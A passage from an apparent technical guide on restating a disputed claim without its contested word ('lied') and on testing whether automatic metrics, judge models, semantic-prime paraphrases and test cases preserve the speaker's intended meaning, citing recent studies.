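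The guessing results don't measure fidelity. A good Taboo description makes people think of the target word, but restatements of what Ana means and what Ben means might both make people think of "lie", so a correct guess can't show whether the model has confused them. The models were also small, and the cards were all in Italian, where related forms may cause more or less trouble than in English. On ten cards that people and larger models also described, Gemma did about as well with descriptions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as with human ones, but ten cards are too few to say much about larger models.

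### Forbidden words in larger models

Larger models rarely use a forbidden word when avoiding it is their only rule. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on writing tasks with one to twelve rules. The models avoided a named word about 98% of the time when that was the only rule, and 87% of the time when there were eight or more rules. Some of the failures may be scoring errors. Three models often left out the tags that marked their final answer, and the scoring program then searched the whole response, which could include reasoning that named the word.

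Avoiding one word was among the rules that models kept following most reliably as more rules were added. Following every rule at once was much harder, and GPT-5.5, the strongest model, did so less than half the time once there were seven. Many of Vasileva's rules were exact word counts and similar puzzles, which a restatement doesn't need. But a model that has to follow a ban list and a detailed standard when restating a claim must also meet many requirements at once, so people should check each one separately.

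In *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts that had to meet up to 20 requirements. Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided banned keywords in 99.9% of cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 99.6%, while the open models scored between 75% and 91%. Any score of at least 0.5 out of 1 counted as a success, so some texts with a banned keyword may have passed.

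A disputed word may be harder to avoid than an arbitrary one, because it is usually the natural word for the job. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured this in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 2,500 questions with one-word answers. He first estimated P₀, the probability that the model would give a particular word without a ban, and then told it not to use that word. The probability of a violation roughly followed

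p = σ(−2.95 + 2.76P₀)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The model broke the ban in 5% of samples when P₀ was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was at least 0.8. In 27% of failures, naming the word in the instruction had made the model more likely to use it. A restatement gives the model a whole sentence to work with instead of one word, so these rates are probably too pessimistic for Ana's claim. Rana's suggestion of filtering the output afterwards still makes sense, since the filter is so cheap.

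### When a clean restatement is a bad one

None of these checks compares the restatement with what the party meant. All three sentences below would pass a string match and a stem match for Ana's claim, and a reader looking only for contested words might well accept them.

| Restatement | Problem |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm fairly sure the firm said something about the battery that it believed was false." | This gives Ana Ben's sense of the word. |
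| "I'm fairly sure the firm's battery figure differed from what buyers got." | This leaves out what the firm knew, so Ben would agree. |
| "I'm fairly sure the firm issued a figure at variance with its informational position on buyer outcomes." | It is hard to tell what this accuses the firm of. |

The second sentence is the most misleading of the three. It reads well, and because Ben accepts it, the dispute appears to have been only about the word.

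Strict bans make vague and strained sentences more likely. *Gatsby Without the 'E'* (2025) is a rough guide to how this effect grows, though it tested bans on letters instead of words. Models rewrote the first 200 paragraphs of *The Great Gatsby* without certain letters. Banning any one of the 16 rarest letters made little difference to how similar the rewrite was to the original. As the banned letters covered more of the text, similarity fell steadily and grammatical mistakes increased. In the same way, banning "lie" and a few synonyms probably does little harm to a restatement, while a ban that includes "know" and "false" probably does more.

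When a model can't satisfy both the ban and the standard, it's hard to predict which it will break. Vasileva gave models pairs of contradictory rules. When one rule banned digits and the other required numbers written as digits, the models usually followed the ban. When one banned a letter and the other required a word containing it, they usually included the word. If a restating model treats the ban on "lie" as those models treated the ban on digits, it will avoid the word but drop part of Ana's meaning, and the word checks will still pass.

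An easy way to enforce the list is to generate several restatements and discard those that contain a banned word. This can leave mostly vague ones, since a sentence with little content is less likely to contain a banned word. It is better to choose among those that pass by comparing them with the written standard. If they are all strained, the list may be too long. The restater can then allow a near-synonym that both parties use in the same way, as with "mislead", and try again.

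## Scoring meaning preservation automatically

Checks on wording can't tell Ana's meaning from Ben's, so someone has to compare each restatement with the claim it replaces. Researchers in translation, summarisation and text simplification do this with automatic scores that estimate how close a new version is in meaning to the original. These scores weren't designed for disputes about words, and most of the well-known ones predate 2025. But recent studies have tried them on legal sentences, insurance clauses and car repair records, and the results show roughly what each kind of score misses.

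### Word overlap

The oldest scores count shared words. One of the simplest is the Jaccard score, which takes the sets of words in the two texts, A and B, and divides the number of words they share by the number that appear in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The result ranges from 0 to 1. BLEU, introduced in 2002, works similarly but also counts shared sequences of several words.

Ana's claim was "I'm fairly sure the firm lied about the battery." The table compares it with three other sentences.

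| Sentence | Jaccard score |
| --- | --- |
| "I'm fairly sure the firm never lied about the battery." | 8/9 = 0.89 |
| "I'm fairly sure the firm said something about the battery that it believed was false." | 7/15 = 0.47 |
| "I'm fairly sure the firm said something about the battery that it knew would leave buyers with a false belief." | 7/20 = 0.35 |

The sentence that contradicts Ana gets the highest score and the faithful restatement gets the lowest. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) reports that overlap scores miss paraphrases and don't properly penalise changes of meaning that keep the same words. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) gives an example of a missed paraphrase. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same thing, but their Jaccard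 score is zero.

Overlap can work well where people are supposed to use particular words. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, BLEU correlated at 0.70 with human grades for 45 solutions, while sentence embeddings correlated at 0.32. The graders compared each solution with a model answer, and a good legal answer presumably has to use the right legal terms. A restatement has to avoid the most important term, the disputed word, so overlap is unlikely to work as well there.

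### Embedding similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, in such a way that texts with similar content usually get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual score for two texts with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors, cos(u, v), is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The user chooses a threshold τ and accepts any pair with cos(u, v) ≥ τ. BERTScore, from 2019, applies the same idea to individual tokens. It matches each token in one text with the most similar token in the other, averages the similarities in each direction, and combines the two averages.

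Embeddings handle synonyms better than word overlap does, but they can miss small edits that greatly change the meaning. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists several such edits, including attaching a modifier to the wrong noun, swapping who did what to whom, and adding or moving a negation. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a sentence about grants gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

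*LexFlip* (2026) tested how far automatic similarity scores fall when small edits to French legal sentences change the law, for instance by removing a negation or swapping "before" and "after". It compared each metric's drop with its range, the gap between its scores for identical and unrelated sentences. One version of BERTScore gave 1.000 to identical sentences, 0.193 to unrelated ones and 0.982 to the edited ones, so the edits lowered the score by only about 2% of its range. For all seven embedding and BERTScore variants, the drop was between 2.2% and 3.9% of the range.

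Embeddings do respond to meaning and may be able to represent negation, but changes of wording easily obscure that response. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) points out that people usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two, while a faithful rewrite may change nearly all of them. In its examples, word overlap with the original, measured by Jaccard score, averaged about 0.72 for reversals and 0.06 for full restatements. Without adjusting for this overlap, the reversal moved the embedding less than the restatement did in all 180 comparisons. When the tests controlled for overlap, the reversal moved it more in 29 of 36. The problem remains for restatements that avoid a disputed word, because removing the word forces a change of wording.

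BERTScore's scale can also mislead anyone choosing a threshold. *What Comes Next?* (2026) scored 32 configurations of story-generating systems with both BERTScore and a panel of language models. The two methods ranked the configurations fairly similarly (a rank correlation of 0.70), but on a ten-point scale, BERTScore ranged from 8.02 to 9.08, while the panel's scores ranged from 3.30 to 9.39. With a BERTScore threshold of 8, every configuration would have passed.

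### Entailment in both directions

An entailment model takes two sentences and outputs the probability that the second follows from the first. If a restatement means the same as the original, each should follow from the other, so the model runs once in each direction and the lower probability can serve as the score.

Checking both directions also helps show what is wrong with a restatement. In Wahle's example, "My dog is sick" follows from "My chihuahua is sick", but the reverse doesn't hold unless we already know the dog is a chihuahua. If a restatement follows from the claim but the claim doesn't follow from the restatement, the restatement has probably lost something. If the claim follows from the restatement but the restatement doesn't follow from the claim, it has probably added something.

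Entailment did much better than embeddings in *LexFlip*. The edits moved its score by 67% of its working range, and it ranked the sentences correctly 93.3% of the time. But on the apparently easier test of whether a sentence follows from itself, the model gave an average probability of only 0.78, and reached 0.99 for just 1.3% of the sentences. Requiring a perfect score for identical texts would have ruled out the most useful metric of the group. That requirement seems unnecessary here, because a program can recognise identical sentences without a score, and a restatement without the disputed word is never identical to the original.

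### Questions and answers

A question-answering score measures how often questions generated from the original get the same answers from the new version. For Ana's claim, a question such as "What did the firm know about buyers?" would expose a restatement that dropped "knew".

A program is unlikely to generate that question, though, because Ana's sentence doesn't mention buyers or what the firm knew. It would probably generate "What did the firm lie about?", and "the battery" is the right answer for the faithful restatement, the substituted one and many worse ones. It might also generate "Did the firm lie?", which is what the parties dispute. The method can detect lost content only if a question covers it, so it would work better with questions written from the "must keep" entries in the standard.

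There is little recent evidence on these scores, and it isn't encouraging. When researchers recently compared several scores with human ratings of insurance clauses, QuestEval, a question-answering metric from 2021, agreed least with the ratings.

### JUDGEBERT and human ratings

That comparison comes from Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025), in *JUDGEBERT*. They had GPT-4 Turbo simplify 297 passages from French-language insurance forms used in Quebec. Five law students then rated, from 1 to 10, how well each simplification kept the legal meaning. They started from a broad verdict (accurate, imprecise or off-track) and took off a point for each invented fact, omission, inconsistent term or factual mix-up.

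Beauchemin and colleagues trained a small French language model, JUDGEBERT, to predict the average rating. They also ran two sanity checks on it and on the older metrics. Two identical sentences should score at least 99%, and two unrelated sentences should score no more than 1%. The unrelated pairs came from two Quebec statutes about driving, so they shared some vocabulary.

| Score | Correlation with ratings | Pairs scored above the human rating | Identical pairs passed | Unrelated pairs passed |
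| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 82.2% | 100% | 0% |
| LENS | 0.38 | 30.0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Coverage | 0.19 | 27.8% | 0% | 0% |
| MeaningBERT | 0.17 | 82.2% | 100% | 0.7% |
| Sentence embeddings (English) | 0.13 | 76.7% | 100% | 0% |
| QuestEval | −0.05 | 27.8% | 0% | 0% |
| JUDGEBERT | 0.74 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| JUDGEBERT with extra training pairs | 0.97, with easy pairs added | 0% | 100% | 100% |

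LENS and MeaningBERT are older trained metrics, and Coverage tests whether a model can use the simplified text to fill in blanks in the original. The embedding-based scores were usually higher than the human ratings. Beauchemin and colleagues consider this worse than scoring too low, because it lets bad simplifications through. This is partly a matter of scale. A metric that gives nearly everything 8 or 9 out of 10 will be above most human ratings, and a higher threshold might correct for that, but it can't fix a correlation of 0.13.

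Only the version of JUDGEBERT trained on extra identical and unrelated pairs passed the sanity checks. Its correlation of 0.97 comes from a test set in which about two-thirds of the pairs were also of those two easy kinds, and even BERTScore's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.94 on that set. The 0.74 figure is a better guide to how JUDGEBERT handles real simplifications. Neither version ever scored a pair above its human rating, which is surprising because a model trained to predict averages would normally overshoot some of them. Beauchemin and colleagues say that JUDGEBERT may have overfitted, and that most of the older metrics were at a disadvantage because they were built for English.

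The human ratings were also unreliable. The five students' agreement was 0.10 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, and two of them were regularly stricter than the others. If trained people disagree this much about whether a clause keeps its meaning, a high correlation with their average is weak evidence that an automatic score is right about a single sentence.

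The ranking of scores also changes from one task to another. In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) compared nine metrics with human ratings of model-proposed repairs for car warranty claims. Cosine similarity between sentence embeddings had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.73, while BLEU had 0.58. The order was reversed in *BenGER*, and embeddings did far worse on the insurance clauses. A score's good result on another task is therefore weak evidence that it will work on Ana's claim.

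### Judge models with a rubric

A judge model is a language model used to score a text. Its input can include the claim, the restatement, instructions and any background. Its output can be a number, a list of faults or both. In Mo and colleagues' comparison, ChatGPT-4o-mini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the human ratings, almost the same as the embeddings' scores. The researchers inspected the 81 outputs, out of 1,500, that the model had scored below 0.8 and found that many were acceptable answers that used different words or gave a different amount of detail.

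An overall score can also hide a serious mistake. In *Short-form Text Rewriting with Phi Silica*, Tadimeti, Pan and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5-Chat to judge rewrites of short texts from slides. Before any special training, a small model's rewrites averaged 4.75 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, though one narrowed "obligations" to "debts". Training raised that average only to 4.92, but it raised a separate score for avoiding invented content from 4.27 to 4.76. The separate score showed a weakness that the average for meaning had mostly hidden.

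For a restatement, the rubric can follow the written standard and ask for a yes or no on each point:

- **Dropped content:** Does the restatement keep everything under "must keep", including that the firm knew?
- **Added content:** Does everything in the restatement come from Ana's words?
- **Altered content:** Does each part have the same strength and scope that Ana gave it?

The judge should also quote the words each answer is based on, so that a person can check the answer. An answer like "the restatement leaves out that the firm knew" may still be wrong, but it is much easier to check than a score of 7.

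A judge model can be a poor standard for testing other scores. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a tool that makes small changes to a text, such as adding spaces or typos, so that researchers can see whether a model's answers change. To check whether the changes kept the meaning, Tran had Llama-3.3-70B judge 313 pairs of texts. It judged the meaning to be the same in all the pairs with formatting changes, 74% of those with word-level changes (which include typos, synonyms and dropped function words), and 15% of those in a control group where the changes did alter the content.

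Those rates are the judge model's verdicts, which were not checked against human labels. Some of the word-level changes it rejected may have altered the meaning, since a synonym or a missing word can do that, while other rejections may be mistakes. The judge also accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that began "Why did the capital of France", which is odd and may change the question. All 313 pairs came from only six original texts, which Tran describes as too few for a validated ranking of the changes.

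Tran also reports a rank correlation of 0.57 between cosine similarity and the judge's verdicts. Without human ratings, nobody can tell how much of this agreement is on the right answer, because both methods may fail on the same sentences.

### When the party uses the word in an unusual way

All of these scores have a deeper problem when the dispute is about a word, although this conclusion comes from reasoning, not an experiment. A score computed only from the original sentence and the restatement has to rely on what the words usually mean, and "lied" usually has Ben's sense. In that sense, the substituted restatement is nearly perfect, while the faithful one looks wrong because a firm can know that a statement will mislead buyers and still believe the statement is true. Two-way entailment, which did well on reversed laws, would probably accept the substituted restatement and reject the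 faithful one.

A better metric wouldn't help if it still compared only two sentences. Suppose that Carl, who uses "lied" as Ben does, says exactly the same sentence as Ana, but a different restatement is faithful to each of them. Each restatement's score would be the same whether Ana or Carl was speaking. The higher-scoring one would be wrong for one of them, and a tie wouldn't identify the right one for either. Since metrics and models learn mostly from common usage, they are more likely to pick the wrong restatement for Ana.

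JUDGEBERT deals with a milder form of the problem. In everyday speech, "automobile" and "vehicle" can mean the same thing, but Beauchemin and colleagues explain that in Quebec law a vehicle can run on human power, so a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. They were able to train a model on ratings from people who knew the legal usage. Ana's usage may be hers alone, and nobody has hundreds of rated examples of it.

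One possible fix is to give the judge model the speaker's explanation along with the sentence. Suppose Ana has also said, "I don't care whether they believed the ten hours. They knew people would get the wrong idea." If the prompt includes this, the judge's input for Ana differs from its input for Carl, so the argument about m no longer applies. There is some reason to expect the judge to use the explanation, because in Wu and Xiao's tests, GPT-6-astra followed unusual definitions almost every time the prompt stated them.

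This reply seems right but incomplete, because Ana may not have explained what she meant, or may have given an explanation she would later take back. If the restating model had the same explanation as the judge, the judge may only confirm that the restatement matches it. That is useful, but it isn't an independent check on what she meant.

A judge could also ignore the explanation and score the restatements by the disputed word's usual sense. This is easy to test by changing the explanation while keeping both restatements the same. With Ana's explanation, r₁ should score higher. With one from Carl, such as "They said ten hours and didn't believe it", r₂ should score higher. If the same restatement scores higher both times, the judge isn't using what the party said.

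### Testing a score with decoys

The best way to test whether a score works on this task is to try it on decoys, which are restatements that someone has made wrong on purpose, so their faults are already known. For Ana's claim, the decoys can drop "knew", change how sure she is, or swap in Ben's sense of the word.

Both the faithful restatements and the decoys should include some with high word overlap and some with low, as *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* recommends. Otherwise a score could pass the test by rewarding familiar wording.

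The scores in this table are invented. The cosine is between each sentence and Ana's original claim, and the judge scores are out of 10.

| Restatement | Cosine | Judge with the claim only | Judge with Ana's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Faithful:** "I'm fairly sure the firm said something about the battery that it knew would leave buyers with a false belief." | 0.78 | 6 | 9 |
| **Faithful, reworded:** "I'm pretty confident the company gave out a battery figure knowing that customers would get the wrong idea." | 0.66 | 5 | 8 |
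| **"Knew" dropped:** "I'm fairly sure the firm said something about the battery that left buyers with a false belief." | 0.79 | 5 | 4 |
| **Strength changed:** "The firm said something about the battery that it knew would leave buyers with a false belief." | 0.75 | 6 | 7 |
| **Sense swapped:** "I'm fairly sure the firm said something about the battery that it believed was false." | 0.84 | 9 | 3 |
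| **Sense swapped, reworded:** "I'm pretty confident the company gave out a battery figure that it thought was untrue." | 0.71 | 8 | 3 |

No cosine threshold separates the faithful restatements from the decoys, because any threshold low enough to accept the reworded faithful restatement, at 0.66, also accepts all four decoys. The judge given only the claim does no better, and gives its highest scores to the two restatements in Ben's sense. When the judge also has Ana's explanation, a threshold of 8 accepts both faithful restatements and rejects every decoy.

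That threshold has little room for error, because the decoy that leaves out "I'm fairly sure" scored 7. It would be sensible to ask about the strength of a claim separately instead of relying on the overall score. Which decoys get through matters as well as how many, because dropping "knew" hides the real disagreement, while swapping the sense creates a false one about whether the firm believed its own figure.

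Six sentences about one claim are too few to show that a score is good, although they can show that it is bad. A proper test needs decoys from many claims, with some claims held back to check the chosen threshold. Even if a judge rejects all 20 decoys of one kind, its true rate of accepting such decoys could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. A person should write the decoys or at least read them, since a model may produce decoys that are too obvious or that accidentally keep the original meaning.

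### Judges that favour their own family

The judge may come from the same company as the restating model, or even be the same model, and several recent studies suggest that this makes it too generous. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told who had written them. For each answer, Ansari and colleagues calculated

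D = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote it)

A rank of 1 is best, so a positive D means a model ranked its own answer higher than the other models did. Because all the models rank the same answer, a model can't get a positive D just by writing good answers. D averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models favoured their own answers. The bias appeared with and without a grading rubric. Telling the judges who wrote each answer reduced it by only about 0.09 places, so hiding the names is not a solution.

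Clear criteria don't remove the bias either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. Among outputs that failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own work and that of unrelated models. On the coding tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, but it was right 97% of the time overall, so the ratio comes from few errors. On the instruction-following tasks, eleven of the twelve judges favoured their own work, but the effect was statistically clear for only two.

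They also found that self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two outputs directly than when they scored each one against criteria. In medical conversations, it was also stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit. If this holds for restatements, it is better to ask the judge whether everything in a restatement comes from Ana than to ask whether the restatement adds anything.

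The bias can extend to other models in the judge's family. Spiliopoulou and colleagues reported this in 2025 after adjusting for the quality of the answers. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found it again in a test where no model judged its own work. Across four families of older open-weight models, answers got 6.7 percentage points more support from a judge in their own family than from other judges. Results were mixed in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where Gemma and Llama judges favoured their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge disfavoured its own by 2.8 points.

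Awuni and colleagues also found a possible reason for the family effect. Judges tended to favour text that was easy for them to predict, and text from their own family was easier. Controlling for predictability shrank the effect by 61%, though they don't claim that predictability causes it. If it does, the bias could disadvantage Ana even when the judge comes from another family, because a restatement in the usual sense of "lied" is probably more predictable than one in hers. Substitution tests that use a model's probabilities as their score could have the same problem.

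It therefore makes sense to choose a judge from a different model family than the restating model, or to use several judges. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among judges from five families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. Judges that compare two restatements should see them in both orders, because in Awuni and colleagues' test, swapping the order changed the winner 55.4% of the time. A mixed panel can still agree on a wrong verdict about Ana's claim if every model on it takes "lied" in the usual sense, so each judge should also have to reject the decoy restatements that swap in a different sense of the word.

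## Testing a restatement by substitution and by test cases

Ana and Carl can mean different things by the same sentence, so the sentence alone isn't enough to check a restatement. Their other uses of the word can help. A good restatement of Ana's charge should fit similar remarks she has made about other people and predict what she would say about new cases.

### Putting the restatement back

In a substitution test, someone collects sentences in which a party used the disputed word, replaces the word with the matching phrase from the restatement, and asks whether the party would still say the result. Suppose Ana once said, "My landlord lied about the damp. He told me the walls had been painted in March, which was true, and let me think they were dry." Replacing "lied" with the phrase from her restated battery claim, "said something he knew would leave me with a false belief", keeps her meaning.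 Replacing it with Ben's sense, "said something he believed was false", contradicts her next sentence.

Remarks in which a party denies that the word applies are also useful. If Ben once said, "The salesman told her the tyres were new so that she'd think the car was safe, but he didn't lie", then replacing "lie" with Ana's phrase would make Ben contradict himself, while replacing it with his own phrase would not.

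A failed substitution is harder to interpret. Ana may also say "my weather app lied again", where neither phrase fits because an app doesn't know or believe anything. This loose use of the word doesn't show that the restatement misreads her charge against the firm. The restatement only has to capture that charge, so remarks about similar situations should count for more.

### Paraphrasing in basic words

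Linguists who work with Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM) use this test routinely. Their theory holds that most if not all languages share a small set of basic meanings, called semantic primes, which nobody can define in simpler terms. In English they include "someone", "know", "want", "bad" and "because". Griffith University's *Chart of NSM Semantic Primes* (2017) lists the English words for the primes, with more than one word for some, such as "other" and "else".

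The linguists paraphrase a word using these primes, and call the result an explication. They may add a few words that are more complex than primes, called molecules, when an explication would otherwise get too long. In effect, linguists using NSM avoid nearly the whole dictionary instead of one word and its synonyms. They then substitute a draft explication into real sentences and check that it keeps the word's meaning, captures what follows from that meaning, and contains nothing unnecessary.

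Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models*, automated these checks. They gave language models a word and a few example sentences, asked for an explication, and scored the result. Their legality score measures how closely an explication keeps to the primes:

legality = 10 × (primes − molecules) / total words

Common function words such as "of" and "that" count towards the total but not as molecules. An explication made entirely of primes scores 10.

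Here is Ana's charge in something close to this vocabulary: "This firm says something. It knows that buyers will think something not true because of this." Of its 16 words, ten are primes, two ("firm" and "buyers") are molecules, and four are function words, so the score is 10 × (10 − 2) / 16 = 5. Replacing "knows" with "thinks", which is also a prime, changes the charge but leaves the score at 5, because legality is a check on vocabulary, much like a ban list.

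To check meaning, Baartmans and colleagues used a short passage x with the target word w masked. A model estimated the probability of w from the passage alone, and then again with the explication e added. The gain is

Δ_base = log p(w | x, e) − log p(w | x)

If the explication raises the word's probability from 2% to 30%, the gain is log 15, or about 2.7 using natural logarithms.

Two further tests adjust this figure. The minimality test removes the last line of the explication, then the line before it, and averages the change in log-probability (Δ_min). If those lines mattered, the word should become less likely each time. The entailment test leaves the explication whole, removes two sentences from the surrounding passage, one at a time, and again averages the change (Δ_ent). For example, if removing "She was feeling very sad" makes "cry" less likely, the explication of "cry" probably left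 out the sadness.

The substitutability score combines the three as

Δ_base − Δ_min + Δ_ent

with a cap of 40, averaged over several passages and three small grader models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-3-12B). The overall score is twice the sum of legality and substitutability, or zero if the explication contains the target word.

Baartmans and colleagues also trained two small models, DeepNSM-1B and DeepNSM-8B, and compared them with other models on 149 words. The table includes dictionary definitions for comparison.

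| Source of the paraphrase | Overall score | Legality | Substitutability | Contained the target word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dictionary definitions | 13.4 | −4.7 | 12.14 | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6.1 | −0.4 | 6.82 | 45.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.0 | 2.3 | 7.86 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22.2 | 5.1 | 6.40 | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.9 | 4.6 | 6.95 | 1.3% |
| DeepNSM-1B | 23.2 | 5.1 | 7.02 | 5.4% |
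| DeepNSM-8B | 24.6 | 5.4 | 7.34 | 3.3% |

The DeepNSM models have the best overall scores, partly because their training examples were selected using the same score. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the examples, and Baartmans and colleagues kept only those that scored at least 35. When they trained the 8B model on unfiltered examples instead, it scored 22.2, the same as Gemini.

They also ranked the explications without knowing which model had written each one. DeepNSM-8B came first 33% of the time, GPT-4o 28%, Gemini 21% and DeepNSM-1B 13%. This supports the 8B model's lead, but not the 1B model's lead over GPT-4o in overall score. DeepNSM-1B also made some serious mistakes. Its explication of "elbow" put the elbow where the hand touches the body, and its explication of "rough" said that rough things do not have small things on the outside.

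The simple vocabulary did help with translation. Baartmans and colleagues translated the texts into five languages with few online resources, such as Kinyarwanda and Dzongkha, and back into English. In all five, DeepNSM-8B's explications ended up closer to their original wording than dictionary definitions did. That might be useful if Ana and Ben spoke different languages, but a wrong restatement can translate just as well as a right one.

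### When both parties use the same word

The dictionary definitions had by far the highest substitutability score. Baartmans and colleagues call this "cheating", because the definitions used few primes and often repeated the target word. The result still shows that the substitution score measures how strongly a paraphrase brings the word to mind. In the battery dispute, "told an untruth" would probably score very high, because it is nearly a synonym of "lied".

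A longer list of banned words can exclude synonyms, but the missing word is still "lied" for both Ana and Ben. Like the scores that compare two sentences, this score can favour Ben's sense even in Ana's passages, because his is the usual one. NSM has the same problem, since it usually describes how a whole community uses a word, which doesn't show what Ana means by it. For example, one study listed in NSM Approach's *(E) lie*, a bibliography of NSM research on the word, compares English "white lies" with French "pieux mensonges" and finds that the two categories overlap but have different connotations.

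One fix is to put Ana's and Ben's passages in separate sets and test both restatements on each set. Let G(r, P) be the average gain Δ_base when restatement r accompanies the passages in set P, where r is either r_A for Ana or r_B for Ben. The gains below are invented.

| Restatement | Ana's passages | Ben's passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's (r_A) | 3.1 | 1.2 |
| Ben's (r_B) | 3.4 | 4.0 |

Ben's restatement has the higher gain even in Ana's passages, so simply choosing the higher number would give her his meaning. But the gap is much smaller there than in his own passages. We can measure this with

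D = [G(r_A, Ana) − G(r_B, Ana)] − [G(r_A, Ben) − G(r_B, Ben)]

which is (3.1 − 3.4) − (1.2 − 4.0) = 2.5. Any general tendency of Ben's restatement to suggest "lied" affects both brackets equally and cancels out. A positive D means that each restatement fits its own party's passages better than a swap would. If the model had mixed up the two parties, D would be −2.5.

This repair is only a proposal, and Baartmans and colleagues didn't test anything like it. It can't confirm every detail, since a restatement of Ana's claim that dropped "knew" might still produce a positive D. The bigger obstacle is finding enough passages. Baartmans and colleagues used a model to write four passages for each word, but a model can't write passages for Ana unless her meaning is already known. They have to be her own remarks, and she may have made only one or two. Asking her about new situations is often easier.

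### Predicting verdicts on test cases

A test case is a short description of a situation in which the disputed word applies under one reading but not under another. Someone uses only the restatement to predict whether each party will apply the word, and then each party says whether it applies.

The person making the prediction shouldn't see the original claim. They read "said something that it knew would leave buyers with a false belief" and decide whether it is true of the firm in the case. The word "lied" appears only in the question to Ana, so a model can make the prediction without relying on the usual sense of "lied", and Ana's answer is new evidence about how she uses the word.

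Each case should state all the relevant facts, including what the firm knew, so that the parties can't disagree about the facts instead. It should also avoid everything on the ban list, because a case that said the firm "deceived" people would already imply an answer.

The four cases below for Ana and Ben involve other firms, because either of them may answer to protect their side if they see the battery claim in a case.

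- **Dimmed lamp:** A lamp maker advertises ten hours of light, which is what the lamp gives on its lowest setting. The maker knows buyers will expect ten hours at full brightness, and hopes they will.
- **Lucky figure:** A speaker maker advertises ten hours but believes the real figure is six. Its engineers have made a mistake, and the speaker does last ten hours.
- **Faulty meter:** A radio maker advertises ten hours because of a reading from a meter that nobody had reason to doubt. The meter was faulty, and buyers get six.
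- **Required figure:** The law makes a drill maker print "ten hours", the result of a standard test. The maker believes the result but knows buyers will expect ten hours of ordinary use, and wishes they wouldn't.

The table shows whether the firm lied under each reading. It includes two rival readings of Ana's claim, one that drops "knew" and one that adds that the firm wanted buyers to be wrong. The last two columns give invented answers from Ana and Ben.

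| Case | Ana's restatement | "Knew" dropped | "Wanted" added | Ben's restatement | Ana's answer | Ben's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dimmed lamp | Lied | Lied | Lied | Didn't lie | Lied | Didn't lie |
| Lucky figure | Didn't lie | Didn't lie | Didn't lie | Lied | Didn't lie | Lied |
| Faulty meter | Didn't lie | Lied | Didn't lie | Didn't lie | Didn't lie | Didn't lie |
| Required figure | Lied | Lied | Didn't lie | Didn't lie | Didn't lie | Didn't lie |
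| **Matches with Ana** | 3/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 | | |
| **Matches with Ben** | 1/4 | 0/4 | 2/4 | 4/4 | | |

Ben's restatement predicts all his answers, and Ana's predicts three of her four. Ana's result is weak evidence, since coin flips would get at least three right about 31% of the time. The individual answers are more informative than the total. Her answer about the faulty meter counts against dropping "knew", and her answers about the lamp and the speaker count against Ben's sense.

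Her answer about the drill maker fits the reading in which the firm has to want buyers to be wrong, a requirement the standard for her claim had left open. But she may have excused the drill maker only because it had no choice about what to print. These four cases don't show which explanation is right.

These cases also can't distinguish "knew" from "should have known", because nobody had reason to doubt the faulty meter. That would take a case in which a firm left a pile of complaints unread. It makes sense to write at least one case for each requirement in the standard that concerns the disputed word. Hedges such as "fairly sure" need a separate check, because a verdict about a drill maker can't show how sure Ana is about the battery.

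### Finding the rule behind a claim

In *The Enthymeme Buster* (1991), the philosopher Michael Gilbert described a way to follow up on an answer like Ana's. He was interested in enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise. One of his examples is "Smoking should be banned because it's bad for you." The obvious missing premise, which he calls a rule, is that everything bad for you should be banned.

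Gilbert suggests offering the speaker an example, such as "So then you'd ban alcohol as well?", instead of asking them to defend that rule directly. The speaker may never have thought about the rule, and he worries that, if asked directly, they would accept or reject something without really meaning to. The speaker can reply to the example in three ways, and each leads to a different next step.

| Reply | Next step |
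| --- | --- |
| "That's different. Alcohol doesn't cause cancer." | Narrow the rule to things that cause cancer, and test it with another example, such as dental X-rays. |
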